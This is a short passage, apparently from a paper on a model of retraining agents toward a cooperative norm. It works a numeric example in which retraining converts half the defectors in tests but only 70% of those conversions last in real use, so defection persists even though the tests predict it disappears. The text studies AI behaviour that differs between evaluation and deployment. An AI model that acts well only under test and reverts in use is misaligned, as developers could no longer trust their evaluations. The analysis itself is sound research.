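In the retraining model, r is lower when a norm carries over poorly from the developer's tests to real use. Suppose an update converts half the defectors in the tests, but only 70% of those conversions last in real use. The effective r is then 35% instead of 50%. With sT = 0.5, cooperation takes over only if r is at least 39%. From the tests, the developer would expect defectors to disappear, but cooperation would keep moving between about 83% and 89%.
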